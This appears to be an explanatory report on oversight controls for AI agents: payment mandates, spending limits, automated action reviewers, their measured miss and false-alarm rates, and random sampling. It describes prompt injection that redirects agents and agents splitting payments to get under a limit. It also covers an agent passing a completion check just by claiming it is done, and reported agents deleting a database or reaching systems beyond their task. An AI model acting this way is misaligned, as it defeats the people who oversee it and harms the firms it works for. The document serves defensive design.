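A payment is easier to check than most of what an agent does. It has a specific time, amount, recipient and source account, so a reviewer knows exactly what to approve, and the bank keeps a record that the agent can't edit. It also already passes through a system that can reject it, so a limit set there works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Knight Capital's $2 million limit didn't work this way because it wasn't connected to automated controls.

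Payments are also fairly rare. The illustrative firm's agents make 400 a day, or one every 3.6 minutes. Three reviewers, each working one eight-hour shift, can check them all. If payments arrive at random around the clock, the queue formula gives an average wait of about eight minutes, plus 2 minutes and 40 seconds for the review. Few invoices are urgent enough for a ten-minute delay to matter.

Having three people review every payment may still be a poor use of their time. If payments are no riskier than the firm's other actions, one in 10,000 is harmful, or one every 25 days. A reviewer who has just approved thousands of good payments may well approve the bad one too. Ordinary software is better at exact comparisons, such as checking whether the invoice matches the purchase order and whether the bank account is the one on file. People can then review the payments that fail a comparison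 or exceed a limit.

The software that checks a payment should take its figures from the original purchase order and the supplier's record, not from the agent's summary of them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes finance agents that read an invoice, compare it with the purchase order, route it for approval and trigger the payment. If one agent does all of this, a misread amount can pass through every step.

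### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases by agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions that redirect it. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on *mandates*, signed digital documents that let other parties verify what the user authorised.

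When the user is present, a purchase goes roughly as follows in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the checkout.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The *Checkout Mandate* covers what it may buy. The *Payment Mandate* covers the amount, the recipient and the card or account to use.
3. The user sees both on a *trusted surface*, a screen that ordinary code controls instead of a language model. The user proves their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates.
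4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet. The provider verifies it, sometimes together with the payment network, and issues a token for the payment.
5. The agent passes the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart.
6. The merchant's payment processor verifies that the payment belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

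A user who will be absent signs *open* mandates beforehand. These contain limits instead of a particular purchase, and they name the agent's digital key so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs the final, *closed* mandates itself.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user signs | The exact purchase and payment | Limits on what the agent may buy and pay |
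| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent |
| What the merchant verifies | The mandate matches the current cart | The same, and the cart is within the user's limits |
| What the credential provider and any payment network verify | The Payment Mandate is genuine | The same, and the payment is within the user's limits |

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires all this verification to run in deterministic code, even if a merchant uses an AI model to talk to the agent. If a merchant or credential provider can't determine whether a purchase meets the limits, it can bring the user back to approve the purchase.

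The limits matter much more when the user is absent, because nobody looks at the purchase itself. In a sample from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate allows up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and thirteen seconds later the agent signs for a $199 payment. The limits cap the loss but don't ensure that the item is worth $199. Judging by Yan's experiment, limits set in advance probably also protect less well than approval of each purchase.

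In one version of the protocol, "signed by the user" can also mean that the company behind the agent asked the user and then signed with its own key. The merchant then has to trust that the company asked properly.

A hijacked agent might also try to use a single open mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids this unless an earlier attempt was rejected, but it makes the agent's side responsible for complying. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. Since AP2 treats agents as potential attackers, this seems to place too much trust in the agent's side. The illustrative firm should choose a provider that does reject overlapping mandates, and have ordinary code check each purchase before signing with the agent's key.

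A payment limit can be wrong by a factor of 100 if the developer and the software use different units. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives 100.50. A developer who wrote 500 to mean $500 would set a limit of $5 if the software expected cents, and one who wrote 50,000 to mean the same amount would set a limit of $50,000 if it expected dollars. The firm can catch such mistakes by testing each limit with one payment just below the intended amount and one just above.

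### Mastercard's scheme, and adoption in late 2026

Mastercard has taken a similar approach within its own card network. The Paypers' trade news report *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* describes its main products. Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token and verifies that the buyer has authorised the agent. The merchant and the card's issuer know that an agent is making the purchase. Verifiable Intent records what the buyer wanted, and a newer product helps banks and merchants assess purchases by any agent.

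AP2 and Agent Pay differ most in who provides the check. AP2 is a set of rules that any wallet, merchant or network can adopt for various means of payment. Agent Pay is a commercial product, and Mastercard told analysts that it may be able to charge for new uses of its tokens. Mastercard also says it won't support one-time virtual card numbers, even as an interim solution. Firms could still consider them, since a number that works only once would at least prevent repeated charges.

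The two approaches are converging. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the alliance announced both firms' contributions on April 28, 2026, and that a working group will develop them further. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair that group, according to the FIDO Alliance, so AP2's current rules may change considerably.

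Many companies have signed up to support payments by AI agents, but the volume of these payments is still small. In October 2026, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). In November, Visa (2026) announced that more than 140 merchants, payment providers and others had joined its readiness programme, alongside more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets. But the programme is for testing, and none of these figures measures the number of payments. Mastercard's chief executive said the market was in its "early days" and volumes weren't yet significant, though rising every week.

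The illustrative firm can't assume that its suppliers support AP2. *AP2 Mandates*, which describes how the wider shopping protocol UCP uses AP2, specifies that the mandates are active only if both the business and the agent's platform support them. AP2's first version also concentrated on cards, with bank transfers planned for later, but many firms pay their suppliers by transfer. The firm therefore needs its own limits on the accounts its agents can use.

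### Why a $500 limit isn't enough

Suppose the illustrative firm lets its agents make payments of up to $500 and sends larger ones to a person. An agent then falls for a fake invoice and pays an outsider $5,000 in eleven payments of about $455. Each is under the limit, so all eleven go through, and they make up less than 3% of the day's payments.

The agent needn't be malicious to do this. If the firm refuses a payment of $620, an agent that is trying to finish its task may simply split it in two. The limit works only if the firm combines it with others:

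| Control added to the $500 limit (illustrative firm) | Setting | How much of the $5,000 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $5,000 |
| Cumulative limit | $1,000 a day to any one recipient | about $909 |
| Limit on frequency | 3 payments per goal | about $1,364 |
| Approved recipients | The outsider isn't on the list | nothing |
| Delay | 4 hours, with a check before release | nothing, if the check finds the fraud |

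Each of these also has a gap. An agent could get around the cumulative limit by paying eleven recipients once each, or by paying one recipient $1,000 a day for five days. The firm needs totals across all recipients, and over a month as well as a day.

Dakota, which provides software for payments by agents, requires an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before anyone adds a recipient. Otherwise, when each recipient has a separate budget, adding one would increase what the agent can spend without anyone approving a larger amount. Swapping one recipient for another also counts as adding, because the new one starts with an unused budget.

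But an overall ceiling won't stop a small fraud. If the illustrative firm's payments average $300, it spends $120,000 on a normal day. The ceiling has to be higher than that to allow for busy days, and a $5,000 fraud is only about 4% of normal spending. Limits for each goal are tighter, because the firm's goals involve two payments on average and eleven for the same goal would be very unusual. The manager could set a goal's budget when authorising it, as the user does in an open AP2 mandate.

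AP2 supports most of these controls. A user can set a range of amounts for each payment, a total budget, a list of recipients, a range of dates and a maximum number of uses. The shortest interval it offers for repeated payments is a day, so a rule such as three payments an hour would need a mandate that expires after an hour and allows three uses. The budget depends on someone keeping a running total. If the firm uses several banks or wallets, each may count only its own payments, so the firm should also keep a total across all of them.

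A list of approved recipients is the strongest control in the table, but only if the agent can't change it. A fraudster who can't get onto the list may ask an agent to update a real supplier's bank details. So the list should include account numbers as well as names, and a person should confirm any change with the supplier, using contact details the firm had before the request.

### Wrong refusals and delays

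A firm can also screen payments for signs of fraud, such as an unusual amount or a new account. Suppose the example firm's screen catches 90% of harmful payments and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones. In 25 days, the agents make 10,000 payments, one of which is harmful. The screen refuses about 200 good payments and still has a 10% chance of letting the harmful one through.

A refused payment can simply go to a person for review. At the usual pace, reviewing 200 payments takes about nine hours, compared with 444 hours for all 10,000. However, the reviewer may get used to approving whatever the check has stopped. If refusals are final, the firm leaves eight good invoices unpaid every day, and some suppliers will stop shipping.

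It's hard to say whether 2% is realistic. AP2's specification describes how to verify a payment but gives no rates of wrong refusals or missed frauds, and The Paypers reports none for Mastercard's products. The illustrative firm can measure its rate of wrong refusals by running the screen for a few weeks without letting it block anything. To measure the miss rate, it will have to plant some bad payments, because real ones are too rare.

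A delay gives the firm time to find problems that the screen missed. With a four-hour delay, about 67 payments are waiting at any time. If someone discovers that a supplier's bank details are false, the firm can cancel every payment to that supplier that is still in the queue. A review done after the agent has acted can therefore still block a payment, but only if it happens within the four hours.

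AP2 treats a payment as immediate unless its mandate gives a date, so a firm that wants a delay has to specify a date. The firm could limit the delay to new recipients and recently changed accounts, so that regular suppliers don't have to wait.

### Deletion, publication and access rights

The same reasoning applies to other actions that are hard to undo. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task in complying with EU law is to list everything its agent can do to the outside world, along with the data, systems and people involved. This list also helps with safety because it can reveal ways of taking such actions that the firm has overlooked. For example, a customer service agent that issues refunds sends money out, even though the firm doesn't call refunds payments.

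The firm can then sort the actions by what it could do if one went wrong:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft order | Yes, by restoring the old version | Afterwards |
| Placing an order | Until the supplier ships it | During a hold |
| Paying an invoice | Only if the recipient or the bank cooperates | Before |
| Deleting data | Only from a backup | Before |
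| Publishing a price list | It can take the page down, but copies may remain | Before |
| Granting access to a system | It can withdraw the access, but not undo what someone did with it | Before |

Changes to access rights deserve the strictest check because they can disable other checks. For example, an agent that can raise its own spending limit can spend more without triggering the check on that limit. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists financial transactions, data deletion and external communications as examples of higher-risk actions, and changes to access rights should be added to that list.

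AWS recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for higher-risk actions. At the illustrative firm, far too many actions would need one reviewer's approval. If a tenth of all actions change something, the firm would need 56 reviewers to handle 10,000 approvals a day, which is the overload AWS warns against. It would need far fewer reviewers if it kept blocking checks by people for the actions it can't undo. If these include 180 deletions, publications and access changes a day in addition to the 400 payments, the firm needs four reviewers instead of three.

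AWS also allows a reviewer to approve a routine operation once and let later ones of the same kind through. It advises tying each approval to a specific command or resource, and either excluding higher-risk operations or asking for confirmation again at intervals. For example, a standing approval to send the weekly stock figures to a particular warehouse would be reasonable, but one to send any e-mail would be too broad.

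Fixed rules should ultimately determine which group an action belongs to, and they can account for circumstances such as the time of day or a sudden run of similar requests. AWS advises against leaving this decision to a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker's message could cause both to classify a payment as harmless. The firm could still use a model like Spielberg and Azaria's criticality score, as long as the score can only make a check stricter.

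The firm can also make some actions easier to undo, which may take less work than checking them. It could let agents move files to a recycling bin that a separate program empties after 30 days, and make any access they grant expire after an hour. It should then test that it can undo these actions. Shi and DiFranzo found a clearly described way to recover from a wrong action in only two of the 63 papers and documents they audited.

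### Holding one action while other work continues

A blocking check can hold a payment without stopping the whole agent. If 20 equally busy agents share the illustrative firm's work, each makes 20 payments a day. An agent that waited just over ten minutes for each payment would lose almost three and a half hours a day. If the firm holds only the payment, the agent can collect quotes for another order during the check.

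To let the agent keep working while a payment awaits approval, the harness saves the proposed payment and the reasons for it, then sends both to a reviewer. AWS describes software that could support this, in which the agent acknowledges a request immediately, the approval process continues in the background, and the user checks back later for the result. AWS also warns that if an agent's program simply waits for the reviewer, it may fail to answer the system's regular health checks. AWS's service shuts down a session after 15 minutes without an answer.

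The agent can take about 36 actions while a payment waits, and some of them may depend on the payment. For example, the agent might tell the supplier that the invoice is settled, or cancel an alternative order because it expects the goods to arrive. The harness should hold these actions too. The agent can't always tell which actions depend on the payment, so when in doubt, it's safer to hold every action that serves the same goal and let the agent work on a different goal.

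Held payments must also count towards the budget. If $1,000 remains and three payments of $455 are waiting, each fits the budget on its own, but together they come to $1,365. Dakota avoids this by counting scheduled payments as spent in the period when they fall due.

By the time a reviewer approves a held action, the facts may have changed. The supplier may have corrected the invoice, or another agent may have paid it. The firm should repeat the exact comparisons just before releasing the money, much as a merchant under AP2 compares the mandate with the current cart.

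Finally, the firm needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. AWS recommends passing the request to someone else after a set time and, if that fails, usually blocking the action. That is right for most payments, but a late payment can do harm, for example if an electricity company cuts off a refrigerated warehouse. The firm should list such exceptions in advance.

### Harm that costs nothing

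Payment checks don't catch harmful actions that involve no payment. An agent can e-mail the firm's price list to a competitor, delete customer records or insult a supplier without spending money. In the published accounts, Replit's agent deleted the database and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without paying anyone, so even a spending limit of zero wouldn't have stopped them.

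Some actions commit a firm to paying money later. If an agent accepts a three-year supply contract, the first invoice may arrive a month afterwards. A payment check could block the payment, but the firm would already owe the money, so the check has to come before the agent accepts the contract.

Payments make up one in 250 of the illustrative firm's actions. If harmful actions are as common among payments as among other actions, even a perfect payment check would stop only one of the 250 harmful actions that the firm's agents take every 25 days.

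## Automated review of every action

The other 249 of those harmful actions don't involve a payment. The illustrative firm would need 556 people on duty to look for them by hand. An automated reviewer can read every action, but it makes mistakes, and people still have to deal with its alarms.

### How a reviewer handles an action

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automated reviewer named Auto-review. Claude Code has one as part of a setting named auto mode. In both, a second AI model acts as a blocking check in place of the user:

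1. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command.
2. Ordinary code compares the action with fixed rules, which may allow it, refuse it or send it to a person.
3. If the rules don't settle the matter, the reviewing model reads the action and part of the agent's record, then approves or refuses.
4. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.
5. After several refusals, the software interrupts the agent or brings in a person.

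OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* document the two systems, which differ most in what the model sees:

| | Auto-review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions the model reviews | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Actions that the fixed rules don't settle |
| What it sees | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls |
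| When refusals trigger a stop | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |
| What happens then | The software interrupts the agent | The user approves actions by hand again |

Neither model reviews every action. Without review, Codex can take any action inside its sandbox, and Claude Code can read files and edit most of those in its project folder. The illustrative firm could similarly let agents read price lists and draft orders freely, and review anything that leaves the firm.

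Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also hides tool results because malicious instructions often arrive in them. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer got worse at catching agents that went too far. When it showed only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest of these agents but blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

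When the results are hidden, the reviewer can't tell where an agent got its facts, such as whether it looked up the number of a job it cancels or made the number up. OpenAI's reviewer sees results and can look up missing facts itself, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

Both systems work best with a user nearby. Anthropic says that when Claude Code runs unattended and reaches the limit on refusals, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent continues. The illustrative firm's agents work through the night, so the firm would have to decide whether an agent that reaches the limit should continue, switch to another goal or wait until morning.

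### Fixed rules and AI models

A fixed rule, such as refusing any order over $10,000, runs in a tiny fraction of a second, costs almost nothing and always gives the same result for the same order. But it covers only what someone foresaw and could express exactly. A rule that lets agents e-mail suppliers would allow insulting e-mails as well as polite ones. An AI model can tell them apart by reading them, but it is slower, costs more and is sometimes wrong.

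If a review by an AI model took three seconds, reviewing all 100,000 of the firm's daily actions would take 83 hours of computing, which four copies of the model could complete within a day. But if 20 equally busy agents had to wait for each review of their actions, each agent would lose more than four hours a day. Using fixed rules to settle 90% of the actions first would reduce that to about 25 minutes.

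At one cent a review, reviewing every action would cost $1,000 a day. If the first wrong action in each of the ten daily faults costs $5,000, a reviewer that catches nine of those actions saves $45,000 a day. If each costs only $4, the reviewer saves $36 and prevents any harm that would have followed. Reviews could also cost much more than a cent each, since Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

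A *false alarm* is a harmless action that a reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions flagged. *Parallax* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions, tested its checks on 50 legitimate actions. Its fixed rules blocked none. With an AI classifier active on every type of action, the system blocked 18 (36%). In 14 of those cases, the classifier mistook an ordinary action, such as sending an e-mail, for a prompt injection. Its developers had trained it to recognise malicious text, but here it was used to judge agents' actions.

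The classifier might have done well with the right training, so the result is more relevant to choosing a suitable model than to judging AI models in general. The evidence for the rules is also limited. They raised no false alarms in 50 actions, but their true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%, or almost 6,000 false alarms a day at the illustrative firm.

Rules are better for limits that must always hold. In Claude Code, a user can tell the agent not to publish anything, and the reviewer will block attempts to publish. But the software shortens long records, and if it drops the message containing that instruction, the reviewer can no longer enforce it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for users who want a guarantee.

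*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Anthropic customers who combine automated review with other controls. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use rules to forbid the most dangerous commands and leave other decisions to auto mode's reviewer. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set up auto mode so that it doesn't approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto still checks each step himself when he works on systems that customers depend on.

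### What the developers measured

Nearly all the performance figures for these two systems come from the companies that sell them. OpenAI's are in a post titled *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't give the sizes of its test sets.

| System | Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Real requests, which users had approved | not given | refused 0.9% |
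| Auto-review | Invented cases of agents going too far | not given | missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Invented prompt injections | not given | missed 0.7% |
| Auto mode | Real actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Real cases of agents going too far | 52 | missed 17% |
| Auto mode | Invented attempts to send out data | 1,000 | missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | missed 11% |

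The 17% may be the most useful of these figures, because it comes from actions agents really attempted. Anthropic calls it "the honest number". But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but thought the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake if a manager told it to sort out a late delivery and it cancelled the order.

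OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers only three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included deletions and tampering with data, the rate rose to 9.8%. They say that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They may be right, but the miss rate depends heavily on what the tester counts as harmful.

The tests are too different to show which reviewer is better. But Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run the same 720 prompt injection attempts against both products, and published the results in August 2026. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded without a reviewer and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is well below what OpenAI's own test suggests, although Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version.

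No attempt succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode on. But fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded with it off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and left few for the reviewer to stop.

There is less information on delay. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI monitors the time Auto-review adds but give no figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible small effect on cost and delay, so the firm would have to time a reviewer on the firm's own actions.

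Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions from one team at Gusto, a customer, included a refusal, and cites this as evidence that the reviewer "is doing real work". However, at Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a refusal even if each consisted of about 26 harmless actions. Without knowing how many refusals were correct, nobody can tell whether the reviewer was preventing harm or blocking harmless actions.

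Both companies tell users not to rely on the reviewer alone. OpenAI found in its own tests that people and programs could mislead Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI also says the system isn't meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and can't detect harm done inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Handling 509 alarms a day

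Suppose the illustrative firm's reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It catches nine of the day's ten harmful actions, but it also flags 500 of the 99,990 harmless ones, which makes 509 alarms. Only about one alarm in 57 is real, even though the reviewer classifies 99.5% of all actions correctly. Harmless actions are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

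Three people on duty can handle 509 alarms. Each would see about three harmful actions a day instead of one every 56 working days. But if each covers one of the day's three shifts, an alarm waits about 45 minutes on average before anyone looks at it.

The nine real alarms help only if people act on them. If people released flagged actions as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, they would stop only about one of the nine actions. A warning should make them more careful, but they can develop approval fatigue here too. The firm should show the reason for each alarm and keep the action blocked unless the person explains why it is safe.

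Lowering the false alarm rate usually means missing more. Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. At Anthropic's measured rates, the illustrative firm would get these results:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | People on duty to handle all alarms |
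|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 | 500 | 3 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 9.3 | 8,499 | 48 |
| Anthropic's two stages | 8.3 | 400 | 3 |

The second stage removes about 8,100 false alarms a day and lets through one more harmful action. More than 90% of actions never need the slower review, which also saves time. The better version depends on the action. For a change to access rights, the firm might well use the fast filter's verdict and accept the extra alarms. These rates come from programming, so they could be quite different for purchasing.

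Agents can resolve some alarms without a person. In a sample of 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI, Auto-review reviewed 720 and refused seven. The agents found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If the illustrative firm's agents resolved the same share, about 218 of its 509 daily alarms would reach people.

Letting agents try again creates another risk. If an agent proposes three versions of a harmful action, and the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 27%. Both companies therefore limit how many refusals an agent can receive and instruct it not to work around them.

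The firm couldn't use those limits unchanged. With 20 agents, 509 alarms a day come to about 25 per agent, nearly all of them false. A limit of 20 refusals per agent per day would stop most of the agents on most days. Counting refusals within each goal would work better, since the average goal has only two or three.

### When two reviewers make the same mistake

To catch the remaining harmful action, the firm could add a second reviewer that also misses 10%. If the two make their errors independently, they both miss only 1% of harmful actions (10% × 10%), or one every ten days. If they fail on the same cases, together they still miss 10%, or one a day. In general,

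combined miss rate = first reviewer's miss rate × share of those misses that the second also misses

If the second reviewer misses half of what the first one missed, the combined rate is 5%.

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%. They caught 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked, or 15%. The testers therefore did worse on the commands where their help would have mattered, presumably because some of these were hard for both people and the program to recognize as dangerous. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have lowered the miss rate only from 11% to 10.4%.

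An AI reviewer may share errors with the agent it checks. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Claude models that review code, notes that language models can favour outputs like their own when they evaluate them. It raises this as a weakness of its method, because Claude models also assessed the reviews. Auto-review and auto mode both use a model from the same company as the agent. A reviewer from another developer might share fewer of the agent's errors, but developers may train their models on much the same text.

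The firm can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by planting 200 harmful actions in a test system. If each reviewer misses 10%, each would miss about 20. They would have about two misses in common if their errors are independent, and all 20 if they fail on the same cases. This test covers only mistakes someone thought of, so people would also need to check a sample of real actions that both reviewers had passed.

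A second reviewer also changes the number of false alarms. If either reviewer can block an action and their errors are independent, false alarms roughly double to 997 a day. If both must agree to block it, false alarms fall to two or three a day, but the miss rate rises to 19%. The firm could let either reviewer block the few actions it can't undo and require agreement to block the rest.

### What no reviewer can see in the record

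Two reviewers will share an error when the record they read doesn't show whether the agent kept to its goal. Li and colleagues prove this by imagining two runs in which an agent receives the same inputs, takes the same actions and leaves the same logs. The agent has kept to its goal in one run but not in the other, because of some fact outside the record. A reviewer that reads only the record has the same evidence both times, so it gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of the two runs. Adding more reviewers with the same record doesn't help, however capable they are.

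In one example, a coding agent has to update a particular service, which it can reach only through an alias. Unknown to the agent, the alias may lead to a different service that gives identical responses. The record shows a successful update in either case. To tell which service the agent updated, a reviewer needs proof of the service's identity from a trusted source.

The illustrative firm could face the same problem with an e-mail about a supplier's new bank account. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can send exactly the message that the supplier would have sent, so the reviewer can't refuse the fraudulent change without refusing genuine ones too. A second e-mail from the same mailbox wouldn't help, because the fraudster could send that as well. Outside information helps only if it would differ between a genuine request and a fraudulent one.

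The proof rules out a reviewer that is always right, which is a much higher standard than a miss rate of 10%. Li and colleagues accept that a reviewer can still help spot unusual behaviour, and that someone has to show that such indistinguishable cases can occur in a particular system. Where they do occur, though, repeating the review or buying a better model won't reduce the misses.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a small example of this limit. Claude Code has a feature that lets an agent work until a separate model decides the agent has reached its goal. That model reads only the conversation and can't open files or run commands. The conversation will contain the test results if the goal is for all tests to pass, but if the goal is to "finish the project", the agent can pass this check just by claiming to have finished.

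Automated reviewers seem to work better when they have more information. OpenAI reports that its automated code reviewer caught more real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run the code. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could destroy it, and shows the reviewer the result. It also checks whether a destination for code is public or private.

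For the illustrative firm, outside information could look like this:

| What the record shows | What it leaves open | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports that the goods have arrived | Whether they did | The warehouse's own delivery scan |
| An order matches the saved price list | Whether the prices are still current | The supplier's latest signed price list |
| An e-mail gives a new bank account | Whether the supplier sent it | A call to a number the firm already had |

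As with payment checks, ordinary software should fetch the first two directly from the source, not from the agent.

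## Random sampling by people

Even with outside information, an automated reviewer will pass some harmful actions, and its own record can't show how many. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore has people judge flagged cases to estimate false alarms and sample unflagged ones to estimate misses. At the illustrative firm, the people who handle alarms already know how many harmful actions the reviewer catches. People can estimate how many it passes by checking a random sample of unflagged actions, then use both numbers to calculate its miss rate.

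Random sampling can reveal a fault that would otherwise continue, including a kind that nobody thought to test for. It can't prevent the harm done by the sampled actions, because they have already taken effect.

### What 200 samples a day can find

The firm's automated reviewer passes about 99,500 actions a day, and one of them is harmful. Suppose people sample 200 of these, slightly more than one person can review in a day, and recognise 70% of the harmful actions they see. Their chance of finding the day's harmful action is

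200 ÷ 99,500 × 0.7 ≈ 0.14%

At that rate, the first find takes 711 days on average, or nearly two years. There is a 60% chance that they find nothing in the first year.

Sampling works much better when a fault is frequent:

| Harmful actions passed per day (illustrative firm) | Chance of a find that day | Average time to the first find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | nearly 2 years |
| 10 | 1.4% | 10 weeks |
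| 100 | 13% | 7 days |
| 1,000 | 76% | 17 hours |

These times assume that people review the sample as the actions happen, so a firm that waits until the next morning needs up to a day longer. In every row, the first harmful action that people recognise is the 711th on average, and the rows differ only in how long that takes. If one harmful action happens each day, the firm would have to sample about 4,700 actions a day to find one within a month on average, which would take 27 people on duty.

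Financial auditors also separate items they can sample from those they must examine individually. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, tells auditors to examine an item individually if they can't justify the risk of leaving it out of the sample, for example because it could by itself contain more error than they can tolerate. At the illustrative firm, payments and deletions fall into this group, so sampling can't replace the blocking checks on them.

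The standard also warns that an auditor can't find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. If an agent places an order that never reaches the firm's log, no sample of the log will include it. The firm should therefore draw some of its samples from suppliers' invoices or bank statements, and check that each one has a matching action in the log.

### What a clean sample rules out

After 30 days, people at the firm have reviewed 6,000 actions, and there is a 96% chance that they have found no harmful ones. If a share f of the passed actions is harmful and people recognise every harmful action they see, the chance of n clean results is (1 − f)^n. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if all n results are clean, the 95% upper bound on f is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

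Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for samples of more than 30. They wanted to remind surgeons that a series of operations without a complication doesn't mean the complication will never happen.

For the firm, 6,000 clean samples give an upper bound of 0.05%, or about 50 harmful actions a day. Because people recognise only 70% of the harmful actions they see, the bound rises to about 71 a day. The automated reviewer catches nine harmful actions a day, so the clean month is consistent with a miss rate of up to 89%, although the true miss rate is 10%. The bound applies only to the average over the month. For a single day, 200 clean samples can't rule out 2,100 harmful actions.

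The PCAOB standard has an example with the same arithmetic. If an auditor can tolerate a control failing in 5% of cases, a sample of 60 items with no failures may be enough. At the firm, that tolerance would allow almost 5,000 harmful actions a day, so the firm can't simply copy an auditor's sample size.

Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that haven't appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They advise against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. The firm should be just as wary of estimating how common errors are from complaints, since an overpaid supplier may not complain.

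Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence in a document should rise when a partial check finds no errors. In one example, a document is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks five claims at random. If the document has ten claims and the five checked are all true, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to about 82%. If it has 80 claims, the chance rises to only 53%, and the reviewer would have to check 40 claims and find them all true to reach 80%.

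Suppose the illustrative firm thinks a given day is equally likely to contain one missed harmful action or none. If people check a random sample of 200 actions from that day and find none harmful, the chance that the day contained no missed harmful action rises from 50% to 50.04%.

According to the PCAOB's auditing standard, the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on the sample size needed, unless the population is very small. This is true for estimating a rate. If the firm's total actions and harmful actions both double, a sample of 200 estimates the rate of harmful actions as well as before. But the same sample is half as likely to include a particular fraudulent e-mail, so a firm looking for single events has to sample more as its agents speed up.

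Clean results also apply only to the version of the reviewer that approved the actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a monitor can change which cases reach people while looking the same to its users. The firm should record which version made each decision and restart the count after an update.

### Sampling risky actions more heavily

Suppose 5,000 of the passed actions are risky, such as orders from new suppliers, and they include half of the harmful actions that slip through. If people sample 150 risky actions and 50 others each day, they find the first harmful action after about three months on average, instead of nearly two years.

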